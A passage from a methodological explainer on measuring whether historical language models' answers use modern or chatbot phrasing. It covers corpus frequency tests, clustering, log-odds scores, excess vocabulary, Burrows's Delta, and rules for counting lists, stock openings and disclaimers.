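An author who likes a phrase may use it repeatedly, while another never uses it at all. The rule of three ignores this clustering because it treats every place in the corpus as an independent chance for the phrase to appear. *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora* (Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the name "Matilda" in a collection of 409 works of modern British fiction. The name occurs 577 times, but in only five of the books, and 408 of the occurrences are in one of them. A standard test that treats words as independent found a highly significant difference between male and female authors in their use of the name (p < 0.0001), but a bootstrap test, which resamples whole texts, found no significant difference (p = 0.78).

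The problem also affects common words. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, randomly divided 820 long texts from the British National Corpus into two halves, so any difference between them was arbitrary. The ten most common words still differed by an average of 18.76 on a measure that would average 0.5 if words were independent. Evert (2006), in *How Random is a Corpus?*, explains the cause by comparing a corpus to a library, where chance enters when someone selects the books, not when writers choose each word.

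Clustering leaves fewer separate chances to find a phrase, so zero hits set a looser upper bound on its frequency. If the phrase comes in clusters of k uses on average, the bound rises from 3/N to about 3k/N. "Matilda" averages 115 uses per book that contains it. If a stock phrase clustered that heavily, the Old Bailey bound would rise from 0.08 to about 9 per million, still well below 67. The dialogue bound would rise from 4.5 to more than 500 per million, so zero hits there would not show that the phrase is modern. Most phrases cluster less than a heroine's name, but k is hard to estimate for a phrase with no hits.

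Counting texts is safer than counting tokens, and counting authors is safer still. TypewriterCorpus has about 80,000 tokens of pamphlets, but they come from only five pamphlets. The rule of three is too rough for a sample that small. The exact 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, so a phrase missing from all five could still appear in up to 45% of such pamphlets. To show that period writers used a phrase less often than a model that uses it in 1% of its answers, a researcher would need about 300 passages of similar length to those answers, each by a different writer and none containing the phrase. That is only 45,000 words, but 45,000 words from half a novel would not be enough, because they would all be by one writer.

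### The right kind of writing

A phrase's absence from the work of thousands of authors is little evidence that it is modern if none of them had occasion to use it. The Harvard library books make up 97.7% of TypewriterCorpus, and the author of a book rarely answers a particular person's question. A chatbot's answer is more like a letter, a household manual, a catechism or speech. A phrase's absence from 52.7 billion tokens of library books therefore mostly shows that people didn't use it in books.

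The parts of the corpus that record speech also have limits. The dialogues come from a collection that ends in 1760, so they cannot show how people spoke in 1913. The trials include many speakers, but a witness describes what happened and has no reason to end with "I hope this helps." Shorthand writers took down the testimony, so some of the wording may be theirs.

The number of occasions on which a phrase could have occurred is a more informative denominator than the total number of words. "I hope this helps" normally comes at the end of a reply. If a researcher collected 1,000 letters that answer a request and none ended with those words, the rule of three would put the share of all such letters that end this way below 0.3%. That figure can be compared directly with the share of the model's answers that end with the phrase.

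Lancaster University's *Unit 2 Representativeness, balance and sampling*, following the linguist Geoffrey Leech, defines a corpus as representative if findings from it hold for the whole variety of language it stands for. Here, that variety is what an educated person of the period would have written in reply to a direct question. For a model with a 1913 cutoff, a matched corpus would contain private and business letters, newspaper columns that answered readers' queries, household and etiquette manuals, catechisms, encyclopedia entries, and the dialogue of plays. The proportions should follow the questions put to the model. If a third of the test questions are requests for practical advice, about a third of the corpus should give practical advice.

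Such a corpus also needs text from every decade up to the cutoff, and from both Britain and America if the model learned from both. Each passage should be labelled with its author, date and place in the original document, so that an analyst can compare similar passages. Keeping the original line breaks helps anyone who wants to study lists.

Finding these texts takes work because the Institutional Data Initiative's catalogue data give a genre for only about 10% of the volumes. A search for manuals by genre would miss most of them, so a researcher would also have to search by title. Levine and colleagues, who made Talkie, list books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law among their sources. Patents and case law are plentiful and well dated, but their language is very unlike conversation.

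Searching a model's own pretraining text can help show where the model learned a phrase. If the phrase is common there, the model may have learned it from old books, even if it looks odd in an answer. If the phrase is missing there but frequent in the model's answers, it more likely came from post-training.

### Errors that hide a phrase

Scanning errors can make a phrase seem absent by garbling it. If the software misreads one word in twenty at random, a five-word phrase survives intact about 77% of the time (0.95^5). This loss matters little when searching a large corpus. The Old Bailey trials would have about 2,000 readable hits instead of the 2,600 expected, so finding none would still be nearly as strong evidence that the phrase is modern.

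Systematic errors are more serious because they can hide every instance of a phrase from a search. Some nineteenth-century printers set a space before the apostrophe in "I 'd", so a search for "I'd be happy" would miss the phrase in all their books unless the normalising step removed the space.

Cleaning can also hide phrases. To remove scanning errors, Luo and colleagues discarded every paragraph of fewer than 100 characters from the Harvard books. In a novel, each speech in a conversation is usually its own paragraph, and many are shorter than that, so the filter would have removed a line such as "I should be happy to help you, sir". The cleaned text therefore underrepresents the short, polite exchanges in which assistant phrases are most likely to occur, and the original scans are a better place to search for those phrases.

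### Errors that plant a phrase

Modern text inside an old book, by contrast, makes a new phrase look old. Libraries stamp their copies, and scanning projects add notices. Luo and colleagues report that TimeCapsuleLLM, whose training text supposedly ends in 1875, sometimes wrote "Digitized by Google". They used rules to remove ownership stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and similar matter from their own corpus. A modern editor's introduction is harder to remove because it is continuous prose and looks like the rest of the book.

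Wrong dates are common. In *Estimating the Date of First Publication in a Large-Scale Digital Library*, Bamman, Carney and colleagues (2017) traced the first editions of 2,706 books in HathiTrust, a shared archive of library scans. For roughly 10%, the catalogue date was at least ten years away from first publication. Most of these cases are probably reprints, like a 1920 edition of *Pride and Prejudice*, which first appeared in 1813. Such a reprint can make an archaic phrase seem current in 1920. Because it cannot make a chatbot's phrase seem old, the 10% figure overstates the danger for the present purpose.

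The usual correction, dating a book by its first publication instead of its edition, can introduce a more harmful error than the one it fixes. Bamman and colleagues date a book by its core text and ignore any later preface or notes, which makes sense for studying Austen's vocabulary. But a corpus selected by first publication date would include a 1960 edition of an 1850 novel, along with its 1960 introduction. A period reference corpus should keep both dates and apply the cutoff to the edition.

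Serials catalogued under the date of their first issue need the same care, since they caused TypewriterLM's error about Czecho-Slovakia. The catalogue data for the Harvard books include a second date and a code for what the two dates mean, so a researcher can identify the serials and either drop them or date each volume from its title page.

If a suspicious phrase has only a few hits, someone can check them all by eye. Berson (2011) asked in *origin of the phrase*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, whether all 96 Google Books results for "right to privacy" before 1890 were false. At least one seemed to be real, in an etiquette manual that Google dated 1887 but that had a printed copyright notice of 1856.

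### Talkie's filter

Levine and colleagues filtered Talkie's pretraining corpus to keep out modern text, judging each document as a whole by its n-grams, or word sequences. They describe the result as imperfect, citing Talkie's answer about Roosevelt and the New Deal.

The base model gives some idea of how much later text got through, because it had not yet had any contact with Claude. When Luo and colleagues tested it on historical events, it showed knowledge of about three of the 1,025 events after its cutoff (0.3%). But it is bad at answering questions, and managed only 8.8% of the events before 1931, so its training text may well have covered more later events than it could describe.

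A document-level filter is bad at catching a modern introduction to an old book. A 2,000-word introduction to a 100,000-word novel is only about 2% of the text. If about 31% of the 3-grams in any new text are unseen anyway, the introduction barely changes the book's score. Scoring each section separately would make it stand out more.

If a filter removes documents from a corpus because they contain certain phrases, the absence of those phrases from the remaining documents is not independent evidence about the period's language. A researcher should search for the phrases in an unfiltered collection and check the dates of the hits by hand.

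### Looking up three assistant phrases

"I'd be happy to help", "feel free to" and "I hope this helps" are obvious candidates for the test. Luo and colleagues do not report how often any of them appears in TypewriterCorpus, so a researcher would have to search for them. Each phrase poses a different difficulty.

Searching only for the exact phrase "I'd be happy to help" is too narrow. A British writer of 1910 might have written "I should be happy to help" or "I shall be most happy to assist", and the contracted form could be absent only because print was formal. Searching for "happy to help" and "happy to assist" and reading the hits would show whether the habit of offering help this way is modern or only the contraction is.

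"Feel free to" has the opposite problem, because the same three words had an older use. Someone who did "not feel free to" discuss a private matter was expressing a scruple, whereas an assistant's "feel free to ask" is an invitation. A raw count would mix the two uses and could make the chatbot phrase look normal for 1850. The analyst needs the surrounding words, so it is better to search for "feel free to ask" at the start of a sentence than for the 3-gram alone. The choice of country may also matter. Google's help page for its Ngram Viewer, which charts how often phrases appear in dated books, shows an example whose curve changes noticeably when the user switches to British English.

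Chatbots use "I hope this helps" to end a reply, but the phrase could also occur in the middle of a sentence, as in "I hope this helps to explain my silence". A search for the chatbot use would have to cover only the ends of letters and replies, and library books contain few of either.

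## How are words and phrases caught that existed in the period but were rarer?

Researchers can catch a phrase that period writers knew but seldom used by comparing how often it appears in the model's output and in period text. Underwood and colleagues give the example of "primary driver", which a modern model used where an 1888 textbook had "real cause". Though rare in the period, the phrase could still appear in a corpus of several billion words, perhaps describing a wheel in a machine, and a test that flags only absent phrases would then miss it.

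### Television scripts and period books

Comparing a phrase's frequency in the period with its frequency today can flag many more phrases than searching only for those absent from the period. In *Making Downton more traditional*, Schmidt (2012) checked the two-word phrases in a whole season of *Downton Abbey*, which is set around the First World War. Thirty-four appeared in no English-language book from 1912 to 1921, though some of these, such as "unicorn if" and "liar while", were only accidents of word order. Another 26 did appear but are at least 100 times as common today, including "black market" and "from scratch", and a further 260 are at least ten times as common.

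Schmidt also compared pairs of phrases that serve the same purpose. The show's characters say "I must" 24 times and "I need to" eight times, a ratio of 3 to 1. In books of the period the ratio was about 300 to 1. Such ratios are useful for testing a historical model because a model that regularly gives advice will talk about duties more often than most books do. That would raise the counts of both phrases but should affect their ratio much less.

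The best-known pair, "ought to" and "need to", comes from *Mad Men*. In an article excerpted on the blog Isegoria, Schmidt reports that modern scripts set in the 1960s use "I need to" at least ten times as often as books, films and television shows from that decade. All the films and television seasons from 1960 to 1965 that Schmidt checked use "ought to" more than "need to", while every modern show set in the 1960s uses "need to" more. Livingston (2013) points out in *Need To* that everything in Schmidt's chart is set in the same decade, so the difference comes from when the scripts were written.

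The shift is also clear in the subtitles of about 87,000 films and shows, which Schmidt (2014) made searchable in *Screen time!* Films in other languages are an exception, because most of their English subtitles were written after 1990 in the English of that time, whatever the age of the film. Translations cause the same problem in a period reference corpus, since an 1890 letter translated in 1990 is evidence about the English of 1990.

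Some of these changes are very hard to hear. Today "just might" is about half as frequent as "might just", but in 1920 it was about 1.1% as frequent, according to Sapping Attention. Schmidt could not hear a difference between the two, though some British readers said they could.

Schmidt tested whether books are a fair standard for dialogue by running other texts through the same program, WNYC Studios reports. He used plays and radio scripts from the early twentieth century, film scripts from the 1960s, and transcripts of the tapes that Presidents Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon made in the White House. Apart from swearing, which Schmidt left out, all of them closely matched the books of their time. This supports using books to check a chatbot's ordinary vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence for offers of help and closing pleasantries, which are too few to affect the overall match much.

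Genuine period writing contains phrases that look modern by this method. Schmidt told a reader that more than a third of the dialogue in a Marx Brothers film of 1933 is more common today than it was then. Schmidt also scored George Bernard Shaw's play *Heartbreak House* (1919) alongside modern period dramas, once for phrases more than 64 times as common today and once for phrases about ten times as common. Shaw's play did best on the two scores combined, but it had a few phrases above the 64-times threshold, and the film *The Remains of the Day* had fewer. A historical model's answers should therefore look about as modern as real period prose, and a score of zero would be suspicious.

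### A score for overused phrases

Ranking phrases by a simple ratio works badly because obscure words rank highest. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) showed this in *Fightin' Words* with speeches on abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. The odds of a Republican using the word "April" were 7.4 times those of a Democrat, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants. Subtracting one party's rate from the other's also worked badly, because very common words such as "to" and "the" came out as the most partisan.

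Their solution is to take the logarithm of the ratio and divide it by its own uncertainty. Applied to a historical model, the calculation needs these quantities for each phrase:

- y_m is the number of times the phrase occurs in the model's answers, and n_m is the number of words in those answers.
- y_p and n_p are the same counts for the period reference corpus.
- α is a small number of imaginary hits added to both sides, and α₀ is the number of imaginary words that contain them. Together they form the prior, which stands for what the analyst would expect before counting.

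The log-odds ratio is then

δ = ln[(y_m + α) / (n_m + α₀ − y_m − α)] − ln[(y_p + α) / (n_p + α₀ − y_p − α)].

Each bracket gives the odds that a word position holds the phrase, so δ is zero if the model and the period writers use it equally often. It is positive if the model uses it more. The variance of δ is approximately

σ² = 1/(y_m + α) + 1/(y_p + α),

and the z-score is δ/σ, the number of standard errors between δ and zero. The smaller of the two counts dominates the variance, so a phrase with few hits on either side gets a lower z-score than an equally overused phrase with many.

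Suppose "happy to assist" occurs 40 times in 100,000 words of a model's answers and 500 times in 100 million words of period letters. The rates are 400 and 5 per million, a ratio of 80. Without a prior, δ is the natural logarithm of 80, or about 4.4. The variance is 1/40 + 1/500 = 0.027, and dividing δ by its square root, 0.164, gives a z of about 27. The usual cutoff for a single comparison is 1.96, but testing thousands of phrases requires a stricter one.

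The prior matters most for rare phrases. Without it, any phrase that appears in the answers but not in the letters has an infinite ratio, so accidental word sequences go to the top of the list. Monroe and colleagues set α in proportion to how common the word is in a larger body of text. The table does the same, using the answers and letters combined as the larger body and adding 10,000 imaginary words to each side. All the counts in the table are invented.

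| Hits in 100,000 words of answers | Hits in 100 million words of letters | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 500 | 4.3 | 26 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| 40 | 0 | 16.0 | 1.0 |

The prior hardly changes the result for "happy to assist", and it keeps the phrase with one hit in the answers and none in the letters from looking important. But it also gives a z-score of only 1.0 to a phrase that the model used 40 times and no letter-writer used, which is clearly too low. The approximate variance is reliable only when the real counts are much larger than the imaginary ones, so it fails when a count is zero. The z-score therefore suits phrases that occur in both collections, while phrases missing from the period corpus need the rule of three, which here puts the period rate below 0.03 per million, compared with the model's 400.

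The second row of the table has a different problem. A single hit in the answers is enough for a z-score of 4.8 because the phrase appears so rarely in the letters. An analyst should therefore also require the phrase to recur in several answers, as with absent phrases.

Like the rule of three, the formula doesn't account for clustering. A hundred thousand words is about 670 answers of 150 words. If "happy to assist" appears 40 times in them, the z-score is 27 whether 40 answers use it once each or the model got stuck and wrote it 20 times in each of two answers. The second case is much weaker evidence that the model uses the phrase habitually. Counting the phrase at most once per answer leaves two hits in that case, or 20 per million against 5, and z falls to about 2. The phrase should also be counted at most once per letter. Schmidt used a similar argument about *Mad Men* in the article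 that Isegoria reproduces, where "feel good about" counts as an error partly because several different characters say it.

A strongly negative z-score also identifies phrases that period writers used and the model rarely uses. In *Downton Abbey*, the scarcity of "I must" relative to "I need to" was as much a sign of modern writing as the overuse of "I need to".

### Excess vocabulary

Researchers use a closely related method to study present-day scientific writing. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, compared word frequencies in more than 15 million abstracts with those they would have expected if language models had never appeared. They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

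The idea comes from studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, which compared the deaths in a year with the number that earlier years would have predicted. An earlier version of the paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), gives the steps:

1. For each word, find p, the share of a year's abstracts that contain it at least once.
2. Estimate q, the share that would have contained it if the earlier trend had continued. For 2024, q is the 2022 share plus twice the rise from 2021 to 2022, or just the 2022 share if there was no rise.
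3. Calculate the gap, p − q, and the ratio, p/q.

The ratio picks out rarer words and the gap picks out common ones. In that version's data, "delves" was 28 times as frequent in 2024 as expected, while "potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected. If nothing else explains the rise, the gap is also a minimum for the share of abstracts that models helped write or edit. Each abstract counts once, however often it repeats a word. Kobak and colleagues excluded one word, "mitogenome", from part of their analysis because most of its uses came from a single journal.

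For a historical model, the period is over and there is no trend to extend, so q can be the share of comparable period replies that contain the phrase, and p the share of the model's answers that do. If the phrase was becoming more popular, an average over 80 years would make q too low for the end of the period, so it is safer to take q from the decade in which the phrase was most common. In another invented example, 12% of a model's answers contain "it is important to", compared with 1% of period replies in the phrase's peak decade. The gap is 11 points, so at least about 11% of the answers use the phrase where a period writer would probably have written something else.

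That minimum can be far too low, since an answer may lack this habit but have other chatbot habits. Counting answers that contain any of a set of phrases raises the minimum. In *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, Lee (2026) applied the method to 398,296 abstracts and found a minimum for 2026 of 16.1% with the best single word and 33.0% with a set of words. Lee chose the set using half of the journals and measured it in the other half. Without that split, Lee would have chosen some words only because they happened to be frequent in the sample, and the result would have been too high.

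Excess words can also reflect the subject of the texts. Nearly all the excess words that Kobak and colleagues found in the pandemic years were content words, such as "respiratory", while nearly all those from 2024 were style words, such as "intricate". Similarly, if half of the questions put to a historical model are about health, its answers will contain more medical words than a general collection of letters. Lee's results suggest that this effect can be large. The figure for 2026 fell from 33.0 to 14.7 points when Lee kept only the words that three language models all classed as style words. The best remedy is to compare the historical model's answers with period replies to similar questions.

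Lee also ran the method on years before ChatGPT, when the true excess was zero, and still found gaps of up to 2.2 points for single words. A gap of one or two points in a historical model's answers may therefore mean nothing.

### General modern prose and assistant answers

All these methods can show that a phrase is foreign to the period, but not that it comes from a chatbot. The writers of *Mad Men* often used "I need to" in their scripts ten years before ChatGPT existed. "Primary driver" is similarly ambiguous, since it may be common in modern books written without language models.

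Telling these cases apart requires two contrast corpora, one of general modern prose and one of answers by AI assistants. The rates below, per million words, are invented to show the possible patterns.

| Phrase | Period letters | General modern prose | Assistant answers | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you need to" | 5 | 300 | 350 | modern English at large |
| "feel free to ask" | 0.1 | 3 | 400 | chatbot register |
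| "I beg to remain" | 200 | 0.1 | 0.1 | period phrase |
| "in order to" | 150 | 150 | 160 | no evidence either way |

Comparing the table's two modern columns distinguishes "you need to" from "feel free to ask". General modern prose alone would make "you need to" look like the most serious problem in the table and "feel free to ask" look minor, while assistant answers alone would make both look like chatbot phrasing. An analyst can therefore calculate two z-scores for each phrase, one comparing the historical model with the period corpus and one comparing assistants with general modern prose, and count the phrase as chatbot register only if both are high.

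The distinction also helps find the cause, because phrases common only in assistant answers point much more clearly to post-training than ordinary modern phrases do.

*Chronologic* shows that sounding modern and sounding like a machine are separate problems. Underwood and colleagues trained one program on human writing from 1700 to 2020 to date prose, and another to tell genuine period passages from language models' imitations. On scales where 100 means indistinguishable from genuine writing, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra scored 99.3 for date and 23.7 for human authenticity. By these measures, its answers had the right period style but were still easy to recognise as machine-written.

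The second score does not measure chatbot register. Talkie's conversational version scored 32.1 on it and its base model 32.6, although only the conversational version had been through post-training with Claude. The imitations in the program's training data were mostly paraphrases of old passages, continuations of them, or text that filled gaps in them, and Talkie produced some of these. A program trained on such texts learns the features that distinguish a machine's imitation from real old prose, and those may have little to do with chatbot phrasing such as offers of help. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the score much weight, because fine-tuning can raise it fairly easily. A contrast corpus for finding chatbot phrasing should contain ordinary assistant answers, preferably to the same questions that the historical model received, so that differences of subject cancel out.

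The choice of assistant also matters, because the words that language models overuse change from one generation to the next. In Lee's tests, a Korean model released in late 2024 produced the words whose use in real abstracts peaked that year, and by 2026 the typical set had changed. A list built around "delve" could therefore miss words that a newer model overuses. The obvious choice is the assistants used in the historical model's post-training, which for Talkie are the two Claude models.

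The general modern prose, by contrast, should date from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Judging by the 13.5% that Kobak and colleagues found, newer texts would contain a good deal of assistant writing, and assistant phrases would start to look like ordinary modern English.

### Burrows's Delta

Phrase counts work best for expressions that stand out. A text can also differ from period prose through small shifts in how often it uses dozens of common words. Burrows's Delta measures these shifts. The literary scholar John Burrows introduced it in 2002 to help identify the authors of disputed texts.

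The analyst first lists the n most common words in a reference collection, often 100 or more, most of which are grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "you". For each word i, let μ_i be its average rate across the texts in the collection and s_i the standard deviation of that rate from text to text. If f_i(A) is the word's rate in text A, its z-score is

z_i(A) = (f_i(A) − μ_i) / s_i.

This z-score measures how unusual the text's rate is for the collection, and is different from the one that Monroe and colleagues use. Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts:

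Δ(A, B) = (1/n) × Σ |z_i(A) − z_i(B)|.

Dividing by the standard deviation stops "the" from dominating the result just because it is frequent. The table shows the calculation for three words, using invented numbers. Rates are per 100 words.

| Word | Average (μ) | Standard deviation (s) | Model's answers | z | Period letters | z | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
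| you | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| must | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −2.0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Delta is (1.5 + 3.2 + 2.5) / 3 = 2.4. This number is useful only when the analyst compares it with the Delta between two sets of genuine letters, or between the model's answers and a set of assistant answers. If the model's answers are closer to the assistant's than to the letters, part of their ordinary vocabulary has moved towards the chatbot register.

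Delta can pick up habits that no list of phrases includes. In the two invented answers about the damp cellar, the manual never uses "you", "I" or "me", while the assistant's version uses all three, if "I'd" counts as "I". Even if someone deleted "I'd be happy to help" and "Let me know" from a model's training data, the remaining text could still address the reader directly and use "can" more often than "must". A search for listed phrases would then find nothing, but Delta could still show a difference.

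Delta does not show how the texts differ, so a model that overdoes its "thees and thous" can be as far from the period letters as one that writes like an assistant. Genre also has a large effect on grammatical words. Letters use "I" much more than recipes do, so comparing a model's cookery advice with private letters would produce a high Delta for reasons unrelated to chatbot phrasing. Any report of the total should include the individual z-scores, which show which words are responsible.

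Short answers are the main obstacle. In an answer of 150 words, "the" should occur about nine times at the average rate in the table, but chance alone typically moves that count by about three either way. That is 1.9 per 100 words, nearly twice the standard deviation that Delta divides by. The problem is worse for rarer words. The expected count for "must" in 150 words is 0.3, but the actual count has to be a whole number. If "must" doesn't occur, its z-score is −2.5, and if it occurs once, its z-score is 5.8. Because one occurrence can shift a word's z-score by more than eight, Delta for a single answer is mostly noise.

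Joining 100 answers into one sample of 15,000 words reduces the chance variation in "the" to about 0.2 per 100 words. The period samples should be the same length and consist of many short passages by different writers, because 15,000 words from one author would reflect that author's habits. The resulting Delta describes the model or checkpoint as a whole and cannot be used to identify which answers sound like a chatbot.

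## How are lists, stock openings and disclaimers counted?

An analyst counts lists, stock openings and disclaimers by recording the layout of each answer and what its first and last sentences do. Word counts are a poor guide because a bullet point is not a word, and an ordinary word can become a stock opening. "Certainly" was ordinary English in 1910, but a reply that opens with "Certainly!" sounds like a chatbot. Even a single opening word can be revealing. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell which of several modern models had written an answer. It was right about half the time from the first token alone, compared with 20% to 25% for guessing.

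Preparing text for word counts often removes evidence of layout. When building TypewriterLM's corpus, Luo and colleagues discarded fragments with many capitals or symbols, which would remove many printed headings. Underwood and colleagues stripped out telltale punctuation before training their program to recognise machine imitations, so its score is unlikely to reflect bullet points. The analyst therefore has to count layout features in the model's raw output and compare them with period transcriptions that keep their line breaks.

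The table gives a workable set of rules. The cut-offs, such as 150 words, are choices that an analyst can change.

| Feature | What to count | Period look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| List | share of lines that are list items | numbered heads in sermons; recipes |
| Heading or bold | either one in an answer under 150 words | dictionary headwords; recipe headings |
| Stock opening | first sentence praises the question, offers help, or restates the question without answering it | catechism answers; acknowledgements in letters |
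| Closing offer | last two sentences offer more help or invite another question | courtesies at the end of a letter |
| Closing summary | last sentence repeats or praises what came before and adds no fact | morals of fables |
| Speaker's own limits | answer mentions being a machine, its training, or a date when its knowledge stops | a witness or scientist admitting ignorance |
| Two-sided answer | answer gives both sides and no verdict where period sources agree | a real controversy of the time |

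### Lists, headings and bold

Modern assistants usually format their answers with markdown, which uses plain-text symbols to mark headings and lists. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) counts a list item when a line starts with a hyphen, asterisk, plus sign, or number and full stop, followed by a space. A heading starts with one to six hash signs, and bold text is enclosed in double asterisks. A model pretrained on old books has seen little or no markdown, so its lists may look different. The rule for such a model should also accept "(1)", "(a)", Roman numerals, and lines that begin with "First" or "Secondly".

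The share of list lines is the number of list items divided by the number of non-blank lines. In the two invented answers about a damp cellar, the share is 0% for the manual and 60% for the assistant, which has three bullet points in five lines. Transcriptions of printed books often start a new line wherever the printed line ended. The analyst has to rejoin these lines before counting, or the extra lines will make lists seem rarer than they were.

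The rule can miscount lists in period books. Isabella Beeton's *Book of Household Management* (1861) numbers its paragraphs throughout, so the rule would count many of them as list items but miss the ingredients of a recipe, which run on in one paragraph. John Wesley's sermon "The Use of Money" has numbered paragraphs under main heads in Roman numerals. These paragraphs develop an argument, while a chatbot's list items are often single phrases or sentences, so recording the typical item length helps distinguish them. Requests for recipes need a separate count because a list there may be good period style.

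Bold text is harder to compare because plain-text transcriptions do not usually record typeface. A reference corpus may contain no bold even if every headword in its dictionaries was originally printed in bold.

Layout features also tend to appear together, especially in long answers. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,113 votes in which French users chose between two assistants' answers. Headings and lists were each associated with winning, but both associations shrank by about 60% when the analysis included other formatting. An answer with a heading, bold text and a list is therefore better counted as one formatted answer than as three separate signs of chatbot style.

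A model can also keep the habit of making lists without using list symbols. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) argues that formulaic transitions, colons before a run of items, and frequent em dashes come from the same tendency as bullet points. Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with some such habit, since their program's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when they told models to write plain text without lists or bold. An analyst could count colons followed by several short items, but em dashes would be a bad marker for a historical model because Victorian printers used them freely, including after the word "Ingredients" in Beeton's recipes.

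### Openings

A useful test of an opening is whether the reader would lose information by skipping it. "That is an excellent question" and "You ask how to cure a damp cellar" both fail this test.

The rule should flag an opening that restates the question only if the restatement adds nothing and the prompt did not ask for a letter. Counting the words that the opening shares with the question is not enough to tell. In the *Westminster Shorter Catechism* of 1647, which was still in use in the nineteenth century, the answer to "What is the chief end of man?" begins "Man's chief end is to glorify God", which repeats most of the question but also answers it. Business letters often began by acknowledging the letter they answered and restating its subject, which helped clerks who handled a lot of correspondence.

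Another measure needs no list of phrases. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, gave each model the same writing task up to ten times and compared the first five words of its answers. If p is the share of answers with the most common opening and N is the number of answers, the repetition score for one task is

(p − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N).

Subtracting 1/N gives a score of zero to a model that never repeats an opening. If seven answers out of ten open the same way, the score is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.9, or 0.67.

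The measure can count ordinary email greetings as stock openings. In 474 of the 536 combinations of model and email task, the most common opening was a greeting to the person named in the prompt. Removing greetings and headings lowered every model's score by 1.2 to 8.7 points out of 100 but barely changed the models' ranking. For a historical model, the analyst should also remove "Sir" and "My dear Madam". Repetition alone does not show that an opening is modern, since a model that began every answer with "It is customary" would also score highly. The analyst still needs to check repeated openings against period replies.

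### Closing offers and summaries

The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* lists "I hope this helps" and "let me know" among the phrases that show someone has pasted a chatbot's reply into an encyclopedia article. These phrases stand out because encyclopedia articles don't address the reader. The editors also warn that people use many of the same patterns, and recommend looking for several signs together.

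A closing offer of help can be normal in a letter. A Victorian correspondent might offer further service before signing as "your obedient servant". In modern emails, too, a stock phrase may be weak evidence of chatbot influence. Roongta and colleagues found that the typical model used "do not hesitate" no more often than the people who wrote their comparison emails, which came from the energy company Enron. The analyst should count closing offers in answers to letter requests separately from those in answers to plain questions.

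*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting two rates: the share of answers that contain a pattern, and the share that contain it without good reason. Suppose 40 of 200 answers end with an offer of help, and ten of those are letters in which the offer fits. The first rate is 20% and the second is 15%.

Closing summaries are harder to define because they don't always contain "overall" or "in summary". In an informal test, Underwood and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 four descriptions of clothing and asked which two came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. The model correctly identified a description of a sleeve as machine-written, partly because it ended "which gives a light and graceful effect". One of the genuine descriptions lists fabrics and trimmings and ends with "Valenciennes lace", without a verdict. According to Claude, real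 fashion columns did describe effects as graceful, but in reference to a named thing.

Talkie's fine-tuning data included collections of fables, and a fable may end with a moral that repeats its point. If Talkie ended an answer about drains with a moral, it could have learned to do so from period fables. The moral would still be a register anachronism, because a writer of the period would not have ended a reply about drains that way, but it would not be evidence of chatbot influence.

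### Disclaimers

In a 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues found disclaimers such as "in 1914, it is not yet known that *x*" in up to 20% of some modern models' answers. Expert readers judged 64% of GPT-4o's answers and 48% of GPT-4o-mini's plausible for 1914. The team think these percentages are probably too high, because the readers did not mark answers down for such disclaimers.

The 20% comes from GPT-4o, which was trained on text about later discoveries and instructed to write as if it had not been, so it is not an estimate for historical language models. A model pretrained only on text from before 1914 has far less later knowledge to leave out. It could still learn to mention the limits of its knowledge during post-training, for example if a modern judge preferred answers that admit uncertainty.

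A rule that searches only for "not yet known" would confuse the 1914 disclaimer with a sentence that a scientist of the time could have written. The scientist could have written that it was not yet known *whether* a disease was infectious, but the disclaimer's wording, "not yet known *that*", implies that the disease was infectious, so its writer must already know the later answer.

Other admissions of ignorance were common. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin writes that "our ignorance of the laws of variation is profound", and a witness in court might decline to swear that they recognized someone. To exclude such statements, the rule should require a mention of training, a date when the speaker's knowledge stops, or being a machine, as in "as an AI language model".

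Test prompts can also produce disclaimers. *Chronologic* includes 62 questions that nobody could have answered at the time, such as one about a kind of antenna that did not exist in 1924. Its instructions tell models to reply "insufficient information" to such questions, so a model that gives this reply is following instructions. A test for spontaneous disclaimers should omit that instruction.

### Answers that give both sides

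"On the one hand" is an old phrase, and period writers often weighed two sides of a question. It is a possible sign of chatbot phrasing when the model gives two sides of a question that people of the time considered settled. Before reading the model's answers, the analyst therefore has to decide which questions were settled, preferably by collecting several period sources on each.

One confident source is not enough to make a balanced answer count as an anachronism. *Chronologic* asks how central the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India. An official report of 1882 says his advocacy "turned the scale", while a 1922 history by the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu credits Indians who founded a college long before Macaulay's minute on education. Each source takes a clear position, but the question was not settled, so a balanced answer would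 not be counted.

Another question was whether rifled guns would replace the new large smooth-bore guns in coastal forts, as a US Army engineer might have discussed it in 1861. GPT-4o concluded that "each type serves distinct roles". The genuine text also includes a use for both kinds of gun, although GPT-4o's answer can sound like a chatbot avoiding a verdict. This feature is the least reliable in the table because the analyst has to know the period's debates to judge it, and it should have its own line in any report of the results.

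### Rules and language models as labellers

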